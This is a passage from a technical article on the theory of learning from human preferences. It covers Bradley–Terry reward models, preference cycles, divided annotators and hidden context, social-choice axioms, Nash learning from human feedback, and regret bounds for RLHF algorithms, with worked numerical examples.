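| A generative judge | Often none; central to Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization |
| A written rubric, or list of criteria | None needed |
| A program that checks the answer | None |

Programs that check answers have replaced some human comparisons in training, especially in mathematics and coding. Feng and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. They add that this approach is hard to extend to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. For those tasks, the usual training data are still pairs of replies, with a record of which one a person preferred.

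Rubrics and generative judges are other ways to handle such tasks. Several of Feng's co-authors also worked on *AdvancedIF*, a 2025 paper that uses written rubrics to test and train models on following instructions. Most of the researchers behind Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization work at Meta, but their paper reports benchmark results and no use of the method in a Meta product.

A method's popularity in research doesn't show how a company trained a particular model. Meta published the loss it used to train Llama 2's reward model, but for closed models without a published training recipe, outsiders can't tell whether the developer used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, a version with a margin, DPO or a generative judge. They also can't tell how many of the comparisons came from people and how many from other AI systems, or how much weight the developer gave to preferences compared with rubrics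 and automatically checked answers.

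## What happens when human preferences do not fit one score?

Even the best-fitting scores can fit people's comparisons poorly. People's preferences may form a cycle, annotators may disagree because they want different things, or people may be judging something other than what the score measures. These problems have different effects and remedies.

### Cycles

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 20 of 30 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies equal scores, so it predicts an even split for every pair, and more data of the same kind would not improve the prediction.

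Equal scores are harmless because they leave the policy the same as the reference model, but a tiny change in the data can change the policy a lot. If A beats B 21 times instead of 20, A's score rises to about 0.04 above C's and 0.09 above B's. Suppose the reference model gives the three replies equal probabilities. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy chooses A 63% of the time, and with β = 0.01 it chooses A 99% of the time, even though people still prefer C to A in two comparisons out of three.

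### Divided annotators

Now suppose that 55% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Nobody is inconsistent, and there is no cycle. If each pair receives the same number of comparisons, the results are:

| Pair | Share of annotators | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Reply A beats both B and C in pairwise comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. With 100 comparisons per pair, B has 145 wins, A has 110 and C has 45, and the fit ranks the replies by total wins, as the Borda count does. B has the most wins because it beats C by a wide margin.

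B may be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of annotators rank A last. But the developer never decided to favour compromises, and the result depends on which replies people happened to compare. Without C, A would win. A would also win if annotators held the same opinions but compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

### Hidden context

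In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed and her mistakes. They proved that if every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared and the scores can take any values, the Bradley–Terry fit orders replies by their Borda scores, whatever the hidden context. Zermelo had proved much the same for chess tournaments. Unlike the variation in chess results, which is mostly luck, the variation in people's choices may come from their different needs.

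One example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. The average user gains 3.2 units, but four out of five users prefer the answer without the information, so training with the reward model leads the chatbot to leave it out.

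A better algorithm can't solve this with the same data, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons do not, in general, contain enough information to rank replies by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. The ranking is correct when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. They also point out that giving little weight to intense preferences is sometimes an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme views can be dangerous.

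The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example above, the 55% who like A best could pretend to like B least. C would then beat B by 55 to 45, B's total would fall from 145 wins to 90, and A would come first.

To measure the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparison data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the data and the more harmless reply in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

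Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. One version gives each reply its own mean and variance, whereas Thurstone's Case V assumes equal variances. Another gives a probability to each of several possible scores. When the researchers judged replies by the bottom 1% of the second version's distribution, the reward model preferred the harmful reply for only 13% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They tested only reward models, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot trained with this method would behave.

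### Standards from voting theory

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward models by two standards from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score one reply above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, the reward model must produce that ranking if it can. The model fitted to the divided annotators above fails this second standard, because it ranks the replies B, A, C when majorities support the order A, B, C.

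Ge and colleagues studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that for a wide class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss, the fitted model violates both standards for some groups of annotators. A small example, built like the one in their proof, shows how the fitted model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose 60% of annotators value detail and value sources four times as much as detail. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about sources. Everyone compares every pair of these six replies.

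| Reply | Detail | Sources | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Everyone prefers reply 6 to reply 5. The majority likes its extra sources, and the minority likes its lack of detail. But the fitted model uses a single pair of weights for everyone, about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for sources. With these weights, reply 6 loses more for its lack of detail than it gains for its extra sources, so it scores lower than reply 5.

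This failure depends on the scores being restricted to fixed features. With unrestricted scores, the fit follows the Borda count, which always respects a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues point out that a reward model built on a language model also computes a weighted sum of fixed features if one treats its earlier layers as fixed. Developers usually train those layers too, so the features can change to fit the data. The failure of majority consistency is a more serious concern for large reward models because it occurs even with unrestricted scores.

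Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both standards, based on Copeland's method of counting majority wins. First place goes to the reply with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put first. The rule fills each later place the same way and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms RLHF. Another repair keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but changes how much each comparison counts. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that such reweighting can make the result robust to near-copies of a reply, which can otherwise change the Borda winner.

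No repair can satisfy every reasonable standard. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem to this problem. Suppose a rule for combining people's rankings must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and decide between A and B without regard to what people think of C. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only such rule copies one person's ranking. The Borda count breaks the condition about C, which is why C's presence could put B ahead of A.

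### What people judge in a clip

The 2017 system assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. It is a different quantity from regret in the dueling bandit literature. When actions have predictable results,

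regret of a clip = value of its first state − (total reward in the clip + value of its last state)

The value of a state is the total reward the best policy would collect from there. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁). This is the same logistic curve as before, but it compares the clips' shortfalls, or regrets, instead of their total rewards.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older account predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so Knox and colleagues' account predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

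Totals can also leave out information that the learner needs. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the totals of all two-step clips would rise by the same amount, so the predicted comparisons would not change. But the best policy would be to drive around forever instead of arriving. Knox and colleagues proved that choices based on regret always contain enough information to identify the best policies, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips.

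Researchers tested the regret and total-reward models on a simulated delivery task, a ten-by-ten grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep to avoid. Online workers learned the rewards as dollar amounts and then compared short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned the person's actual choice a typical (geometric mean) probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing.

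Regret was therefore the better account, but neither predicted individual choices well. When Knox and colleagues trained reward models on about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret more often led to a nearly optimal policy. With about 180 or more, both always did. Calculating regret also requires the value of each state under every candidate reward function. They could approximate these values on a small grid, but this would be much harder in an Atari game.

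Researchers can also change people's judgments to suit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the calculated regret or total reward of each clip, trained them to use one of these standards, or only reworded the question. Showing the numbers and training people both made their choices follow the intended standard closely. However, when people applied their training to a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the two standards, perhaps because the work was tiring. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. How people judge clips therefore depends partly on the instructions, which the 2017 researchers wrote without testing alternatives.

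The choice between these accounts makes no difference for single replies from a language model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two formulas agree if both clips start in the same state, end the episode and have predictable transitions. Two replies to one prompt meet these conditions. The choice could matter if developers asked people to compare parts of long conversations or a few steps from an agent's longer task.

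### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the single score. Their preference model reads two replies together and estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. The policy then has no score to maximise. It aims instead to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

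maximise over π [minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

If both players in this game follow the best policy, neither can gain by switching to another policy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Kaufmann and colleagues identify this solution with the von Neumann winner, the mixture that Dudík and colleagues introduced to the study of dueling bandits. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to each player's goal, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

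In the original cycle, the von Neumann winner without a KL penalty chooses each reply a third of the time. If A beats B 21 times instead of 20, the shares become 31% for A, 31% for B and 38% for C. That one answer changes the shares only slightly, but it could swing a reward-maximising policy almost entirely to A. C's share grows because C beats A, which is now a stronger choice against B.

Maximising how often people prefer a policy's replies differs from maximising its average reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always writes replies that score 1, while another writes replies that score 0 in 80% of cases and 10 in the rest. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but people would prefer its replies only about 42% of the time. The two goals can conflict in this way when the choice of policies is limited. A developer who could choose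 any policy would pick one that always scores 10 for either goal.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward model does. Their example has three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. The argument doesn't extend to the divided annotators above. Since 55% of them prefer A to either alternative, the von Neumann winner always chooses A, which the other 45% rank last. It would also leave out any mention of Pell Grants, because 80% of users prefer a reply without one.

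Training works much like ordinary RLHF, except that the policy has an opponent.

1. The policy writes a reply to a prompt.
2. The opponent writes another reply to the same prompt. In the main version, called Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy π and the reference model μ, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−α) μ(y)^α.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's reply would win.
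4. A policy gradient update uses this probability, minus one half and minus a KL penalty, as the reward.

The blend steadies the training. A policy that learns only to beat its current self may go round the cycle, from A to C to B and back to A. In the idealised form of the algorithm, where the policy is simply a list of probabilities, each update is

new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) × exp(η P(y beats opponent))

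where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference model gives all three the same probability, α = 0.1 and η = 1. The opponent then chooses A about 57% of the time. C beats this opponent 56% of the time, A beats it 50% of the time and B beats it 44% of the time. The update lowers A to 57% and raises C to 23%, and further updates approach one third for each. With α = 0, the same steps would spiral slowly away from the equal mixture.

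Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy in this idealised algorithm converges to the equilibrium. In many older methods for solving games, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model would take a lot of memory. The proof does not cover neural networks, so they relied on experiments for those.

### Does the game produce better models?

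In those experiments, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, compare the results. PaLM 2 chose summaries from the policy trained with α = 0.125 over those from an ordinary RLHF model 60% of the time. It did so 49% of the time with α = 0, where the policy plays against itself, and 28% with α = 0.75. The game-based method was therefore better only with some opponents. The researchers did not claim that it was superior, because they had not tuned each method's settings and the two methods used different learned models. The experiments also used PaLM 2 in place of human judges, whose preferences may differ.

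Their results give a little evidence about cycles in a model's judgments. PaLM 2 compared 14 models, and the policy with α = 0.125 beat all the others. Among the rest, the RLHF model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat an average of past policies 51.2% of the time, and that average beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. These three results form a cycle, but the rates are so close to 50% that the cycle may be due to chance. The rates are also averages over many posts, which could hide cycles among the summaries of a single post.

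Researchers can learn little from the usual training data about how often people's preferences form cycles. Many datasets have only two replies per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. The InstructGPT labellers ranked up to nine replies, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Even if people judged each pair separately, three equally good replies would appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. To tell real cycles from chance ones, researchers would need many judgments of every pair in a group of replies, which would cost much more than the usual one label per pair.

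*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a training rule whose latest policy also converges. The speed of convergence depends on how far the preferences depart from an additive structure, such as a difference between two scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to models that generate images.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that these methods still average over people. A reply that half the annotators love and half hate can have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and report that this improved safety without a statistically significant fall in how often judges preferred the model's replies.

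### The case for a single score

Choosing among many replies takes much less computation with a reward model than with pairwise comparisons. Scoring 512 replies takes 512 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 130,816. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) finds the equilibrium among N sampled replies without retraining the model, but the number of preference queries also grows with N². The difference is smaller during training, where Nash-MD needs one extra reply and one comparison for each reply from the policy.

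A single score also makes the best policy easier to find. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given reward model has an explicit formula, which led to DPO. In the game, the probability that the best policy assigns to a reply depends on how often that reply beats the policy's own replies. The unknown policy therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and the algorithm has to approach it gradually. To make this process more stable, *Towards General Preference Alignment* adds a second KL penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

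Even with one score, current training methods fall short of the best possible policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward any policy could achieve for a given KL divergence from its starting model. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well below it. A developer who uses PPO might therefore gain more from better optimisation than from a richer model of preferences, although these tests did not compare the two.

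Reward models also predict people's choices nearly as well as other people do, as the InstructGPT results showed. This is a good defence if the remaining errors are mostly noise, but two predictors with similar accuracy can favour different replies. With the divided annotators above, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 70% of the time, and following the Bradley–Terry ranking 67%. The two differ only on A against B, but that comparison decides which reply the policy learns to give.

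## What has been proved about RLHF, and under which assumptions?

The 2017 paper and the papers that led to InstructGPT reported experiments but proved no bounds. Most of the proofs came later. For example, OpenAI split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT in 2022, and theorists analysed this approach in 2023. OpenAI added a KL penalty in 2019, and the first proofs that such a penalty speeds up learning came in 2024. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) described most work on preference-based reinforcement learning as applied or experimental, with few theoretical guarantees.

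They name two recent exceptions. In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues analysed Dueling Posterior Sampling, in which an agent runs two trajectories at a time and learns only which one a person prefers. They proved that its regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In 2020, Xu and colleagues bounded the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Their method uses a dueling bandit algorithm as a component, so it assumes strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, as Interleaved Filter does.

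### One regret bound in full

In Pacchiano and colleagues' problem, the learner picks two policies in each round and runs each of them once, and a person chooses the better trajectory. A list of d known features describes each trajectory, and its score is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A policy's score s(π) is the average score of its trajectories, and regret adds up how far the two chosen policies fall short of the best one, π*:

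R_T = Σ [s(π*) − (s(π₁) + s(π₂)) / 2]

Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit the weights to all earlier answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the weights.
3. From these, pick the two policies whose difference the earlier comparisons have measured least well.
4. Run both and ask which trajectory is better.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of active query selection, but unlike the 2017 system's rule, they limit queries to policies that might be the best.

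The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ (4κβ + 2α) √(2Td ln(1 + TB/(κd)))

where

β = W√λ + √(ln(1/δ) + 2d ln(1 + TB/(κλd)))

α = 20BW √(d ln(T(1 + 2T)/δ))

- T is the number of rounds, with one comparison in each.
- d is the number of features.
- B and W are upper limits on the size of the feature list and the weight list, measured as the lengths of vectors.
- κ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve over the permitted range of scores.
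- λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and must be at least B/κ.
- δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and must be at most 1/e.
- β measures the uncertainty in the fitted weights. α covers the extra uncertainty from seeing only one trajectory of each policy.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as d√T, which is close to the best possible order. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound is about ten times as large. Interleaved Filter's logarithmic bound grows more slowly but depends on the gap between the best two arms, while this one holds however small the gap is.

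The constants in the bound are large. Suppose there are five features, B = W = 1, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, which makes κ about 5.1. Scores then lie between −1 and 1, so the learner can lose at most 2 points per round. After a million comparisons, the bound on the total loss is about 7.6 million, although that loss can't exceed 2 million. After 100 million comparisons, the bound limits the average loss to about 1 point per round. The theorem proves that the algorithm eventually learns, but it doesn't give developers a useful estimate of how many comparisons to buy.

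The learner must also know exactly how each action changes the state. This is rare in robotics, but it holds for a language model writing a single reply, because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a second bound without this assumption, but it has extra terms that grow with the number of states, so it is useless for an agent that sees camera images. Both algorithms also search over every policy that can depend on the whole history, which nobody could do for a large model.

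### An accurate reward model can still mislead

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a case closer to InstructGPT, in which the comparisons have already been collected. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, such as the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, and that the comparison results follow the Bradley–Terry model.

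Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood recovers the reward in one sense. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here θ̂ is the fitted weights, θ* is the true weights, n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the edge of the permitted range. The subscript Σ means the left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap over the pairs in the dataset. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

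A reward model can have a small typical error on the dataset and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose people have compared reply A with reply B 1,000 times, and A is clearly better, but they have compared A with reply C only once. People actually prefer A to C 90% of the time, a score gap of 2.2, so C has a 10% chance of winning that single comparison. If C wins, maximum likelihood puts its score as far above A's as the model allows. The reward model is then badly wrong about only one of the 1,001 comparisons, but a policy that maximizes the score always chooses C. The expected loss is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, and more comparisons between A and B don't reduce it.

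Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist no matter how many comparisons are collected. In a problem with four actions, a policy that picks the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 on average whenever there is more than one comparison.

Their remedy is pessimism. The learner considers every list of weights that is consistent with the data, rates each policy by the least favourable list, and picks the policy with the best rating. One comparison says little about C, so C's lowest plausible score is very low, and the cautious learner chooses A. The loss is then at most

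C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

where φ* is the average feature list of the best policy's replies and v is a reference list, such as the most common one in the data. The second factor measures coverage. It is small if many comparisons help to distinguish the best replies from common ones, and very large if hardly any do. The dataset can be thin on bad replies, since only the best policy needs coverage. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

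Finding the least favourable weights is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalties have a similar effect because they keep the policy close to replies that the data cover. Stiennon and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since people liked the summaries less as the penalty weakened. But the theorem applies to the pessimistic algorithm, not the KL penalty, and it assumes fixed features, whereas OpenAI trained the reward model's features as well as its last layer.

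The same paper justifies InstructGPT's practice of splitting rankings into pairs. If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the weights fitted to the separate pairs converge to the true ones, even though the pairs aren't independent. Fitting whole rankings is more efficient with large amounts of data, though. In the simple case where all the replies are equally good and each has its own free score, the paper's variance formulas imply that splitting takes only about 6% more rankings of four replies, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy.

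### Turning comparisons back into rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that an existing reinforcement learning algorithm can often learn from comparisons without changes, if an interface turns those comparisons into numerical rewards.

1. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a yardstick.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks every reward function that is still consistent with people's answers. If they nearly agree on how the trajectory compares with the yardstick, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
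3. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a score gap. If the new trajectory wins 73% of the time, its reward is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73.
4. The interface discards reward functions that don't fit the new answers.

Suppose the original algorithm needs N trajectories to find a nearly optimal policy and can tolerate an error of g in each reward. With the interface, it still needs only N trajectories, plus a number of comparisons of order

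d² / (α²g²)

where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can fit all its past data and still be badly wrong about something new. For a weighted sum of features, it is about the number of features. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on N, so an agent can practise for far longer than anyone could watch.

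The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward function, which need not be linear, is among those the learner can fit. It also assumes a known curve for converting reward differences into preference probabilities. The slope of that curve can't be zero anywhere in the range of possible differences.

That last condition requires people to sometimes choose the worse option. Suppose one policy always writes a decent reply, while another writes a superb reply half the time and a poor one otherwise. If people always choose the better of two replies, we can learn from their choices that superb beats decent and decent beats poor, but not which policy is better on average. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in this case, and also when the curve is unknown. When no single score fits the preferences, they look for the von Neumann winner instead,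 and show that finding it reduces to solving a two-player game.

A model that chose its tokens at random would be a poor yardstick for language models. It would write gibberish, and people would prefer almost any real answer to it, so all the win rates would be close to 100%, where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

### Why the constants can be huge

The slope of the logistic curve at a score gap of x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and its reciprocal is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. The last column of the table shows roughly how many comparisons of a single pair are needed to measure the gap to within half a point, with 95% confidence.

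| Score gap | Share preferring the better reply | Inverse slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 80 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 340,000 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse reply wins about once in 22,000 comparisons when the reward gap is 10, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. Telling these gaps apart requires enough comparisons to observe several of these rare wins.

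Many bounds contain the square of the inverse slope, 1/γ². In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons needed to keep the error at a given size is proportional to this factor, which is about 23,000 if the range extends to 5 and about 485 million if it extends to 10. The square overstates the difficulty of measuring one gap, which grows only in proportion to 1/γ, but 1/γ still grows exponentially with the range.

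Large gaps are plausible when a question has one correct answer and nearly everyone prefers it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the exponential growth reflects a weakness in existing algorithms, not just loose proofs. Several algorithms compare a reply from the current policy with one from the reference model. Once the policy is clearly better than the reference model, it wins almost every time, even with replies that are far from the best, so the comparisons no longer help it improve.

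Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains in stages and uses the final policy from each stage as the opponent in the next. It also adds a bonus to the DPO objective for policies that might beat this opponent more often. The proof uses the fact that if a reply is at most 1 point better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the range of rewards. As a result, the number of comparisons needed for a good final policy grows as a power of R_max instead of exponentially. Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

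Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a related result for total regret in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Their learner takes the reply that its current reward estimate ranks highest and compares it with another that the estimate also rates well but that might be even better under another plausible reward function. The second reply must be good too, because the result of a comparison with a weak one would be predictable. When the estimates for the pair are accurate, both replies must be nearly optimal, so their score gap is small, the inverse slope is close to 4, and the comparison is informative.

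For rewards between −B and B that are a weighted sum of d features, the regret is at most of order

d√(BT) + d²B² / [σ′(2B)]²

apart from logarithms. The inverse slope has gone from the first term, which dominates in the long run, but the second term still contains its square. With five features and a largest gap of 5, the second term is about 3.5 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes it only after about 200 billion comparisons, which is far beyond the size of InstructGPT's dataset. The result removes the exponential factor from the rate at which regret grows, but a realistic project would still be in the range where the second term matters. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is realizable, that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learner can search exactly through all plausible reward functions in every round. Zhang and colleagues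 acknowledge that this can take a lot of computing.

### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

These regret-minimising algorithms explore on purpose by favouring options whose quality is uncertain. A simpler approach, which theorists call greedy, is to fit a reward model, train the policy on its unadjusted scores, and sample from the result. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may never choose the best arm again if that arm does badly in its first few trials.

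Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a KL penalty prevents this. In each round of their algorithm, people compare one reply from the current policy with one from the reference model. The learner refits the reward model by maximum likelihood and switches to the best policy for that reward model under the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret is of order

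e^η · d · ln(NT/δ)

where η = 1/β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, d is an eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. A second theorem gives the same rate without the Bradley–Terry assumption, with the Nash equilibrium from the previous section as the target.

The penalty helps in two ways. First, the policy keeps some chance of writing every reply the reference model could write. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for the best policy implies that no reply's probability differs from its probability under the reference model by more than a factor of e^η. Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B equal probability, and early comparisons lead the reward model to score A at 0 and B at 1. With η = 1, the policy still writes A 27% of the time, so if A is the better reply, new comparisons will correct the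 mistake.

The second effect is that small errors in the reward cause very little regret. Suppose A and B are equally good, η = 1, and the reward model rates A higher by 0.1. The policy then chooses A 52.5% of the time, and its regret is about 0.00125. Doubling the error to 0.2 quadruples the regret to about 0.005. After t rounds the typical error is of order 1/√t, so the regret per round is of order 1/t and the total grows logarithmically. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/t is about 14, while the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already used this effect for a learner that receives numerical rewards and adds an exploration bonus, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends logarithmic regret to a wider family of penalties.

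The regret here compares the learner with the best policy under the penalty, unlike the regret in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound. That policy keeps some probability on worse replies by design, so a learner can have no regret in this sense and still write bad replies fairly often.

The drawback of greedy learning is the factor e^η, which is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 485 million for β = 0.05, the value in the main 2020 summarization runs. With β = 0.05, the policy in the example would write A about once in 485 million replies, so the first effect would be almost worthless. The 2020 rewards also weren't confined to a range of 1, and a wider range makes the factor larger. Greedy learning from a fixed dataset has a similar guarantee, in which the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε for a permitted loss of ε, while earlier bounds for general preferences grew as 1/ε². For a million candidate reward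 functions, data sampled from the reference model, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Bradley–Terry version of this guarantee requires about 200,000 comparisons when β = 1 and about 10²³ when β = 0.05.

These constants explain why Chen and colleagues can object that a policy's own randomness explores too little, even though Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling is enough. The proof concerns how regret grows with T when the penalty is fixed and the range of rewards is narrow, while the objection concerns a wide range. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with exploration bonuses, with slightly higher total regret.

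Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets a stronger guarantee by judging only the reply that the reward model ranks first. Under this criterion, the total expected regret of greedy learning stays bounded as learning continues, and with a fixed dataset the number of comparisons needed grows only as ln(1/ε). Once the reward model's errors are small enough, its top-ranked reply is exactly right, and the probability that the errors are still too large falls exponentially with more data.

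This argument assumes that the best reply to every prompt beats all others by some minimum margin, under every reward function that the learner might fit. Kang presents this as a restriction to cases where users could notice the difference. The condition is demanding for text because changing one word in the best reply usually gives another that is almost as good. It is also impossible to search all possible replies for the top-ranked one.

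### Which assumptions can a developer check?

| Assumption | Results that need it | Can a language-model developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is a weighted sum of known features | Pacchiano and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Only in part: freezing the features is easy, but people's preferences may depend on something else |
| The learner's reward functions include the true one | Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues; Kang | Bad predictions can refute it, but good ones can't confirm it |
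| Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model | All the results above for a single score, though Wang and colleagues allow other known curves | Yes, with repeated judgments of the same pairs |
| The data cover the best policy | Zhu and colleagues | No, because the best policy is unknown |
| The data cover the reference model | The fixed-dataset results of Wu and colleagues and Kang | Largely, by sampling the replies from that model |
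| The best reply leads by a minimum margin | Kang | No, and near-copies of the best reply suggest that it fails |

Checking the Bradley–Terry model would cost more than the usual practice of collecting one label per pair. Realizability, the assumption that the reward model can represent what people want, is harder to judge. InstructGPT's reward models may have been close to the best possible accuracy or well below it, so their remaining errors could be due to noise or to a failure of this assumption.

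The proofs also assume that the learner finds the exact maximum likelihood fit, and the greedy results assume that it finds the exact best policy under the penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests of PPO suggest that the second assumption fails in practice. This matters for greedy sampling because a PPO-trained policy may have almost stopped giving some replies that the exact solution would keep. A developer can check for this by sampling replies from the reference model and counting how many are less probable under the trained policy by more than the permitted factor of e^η.

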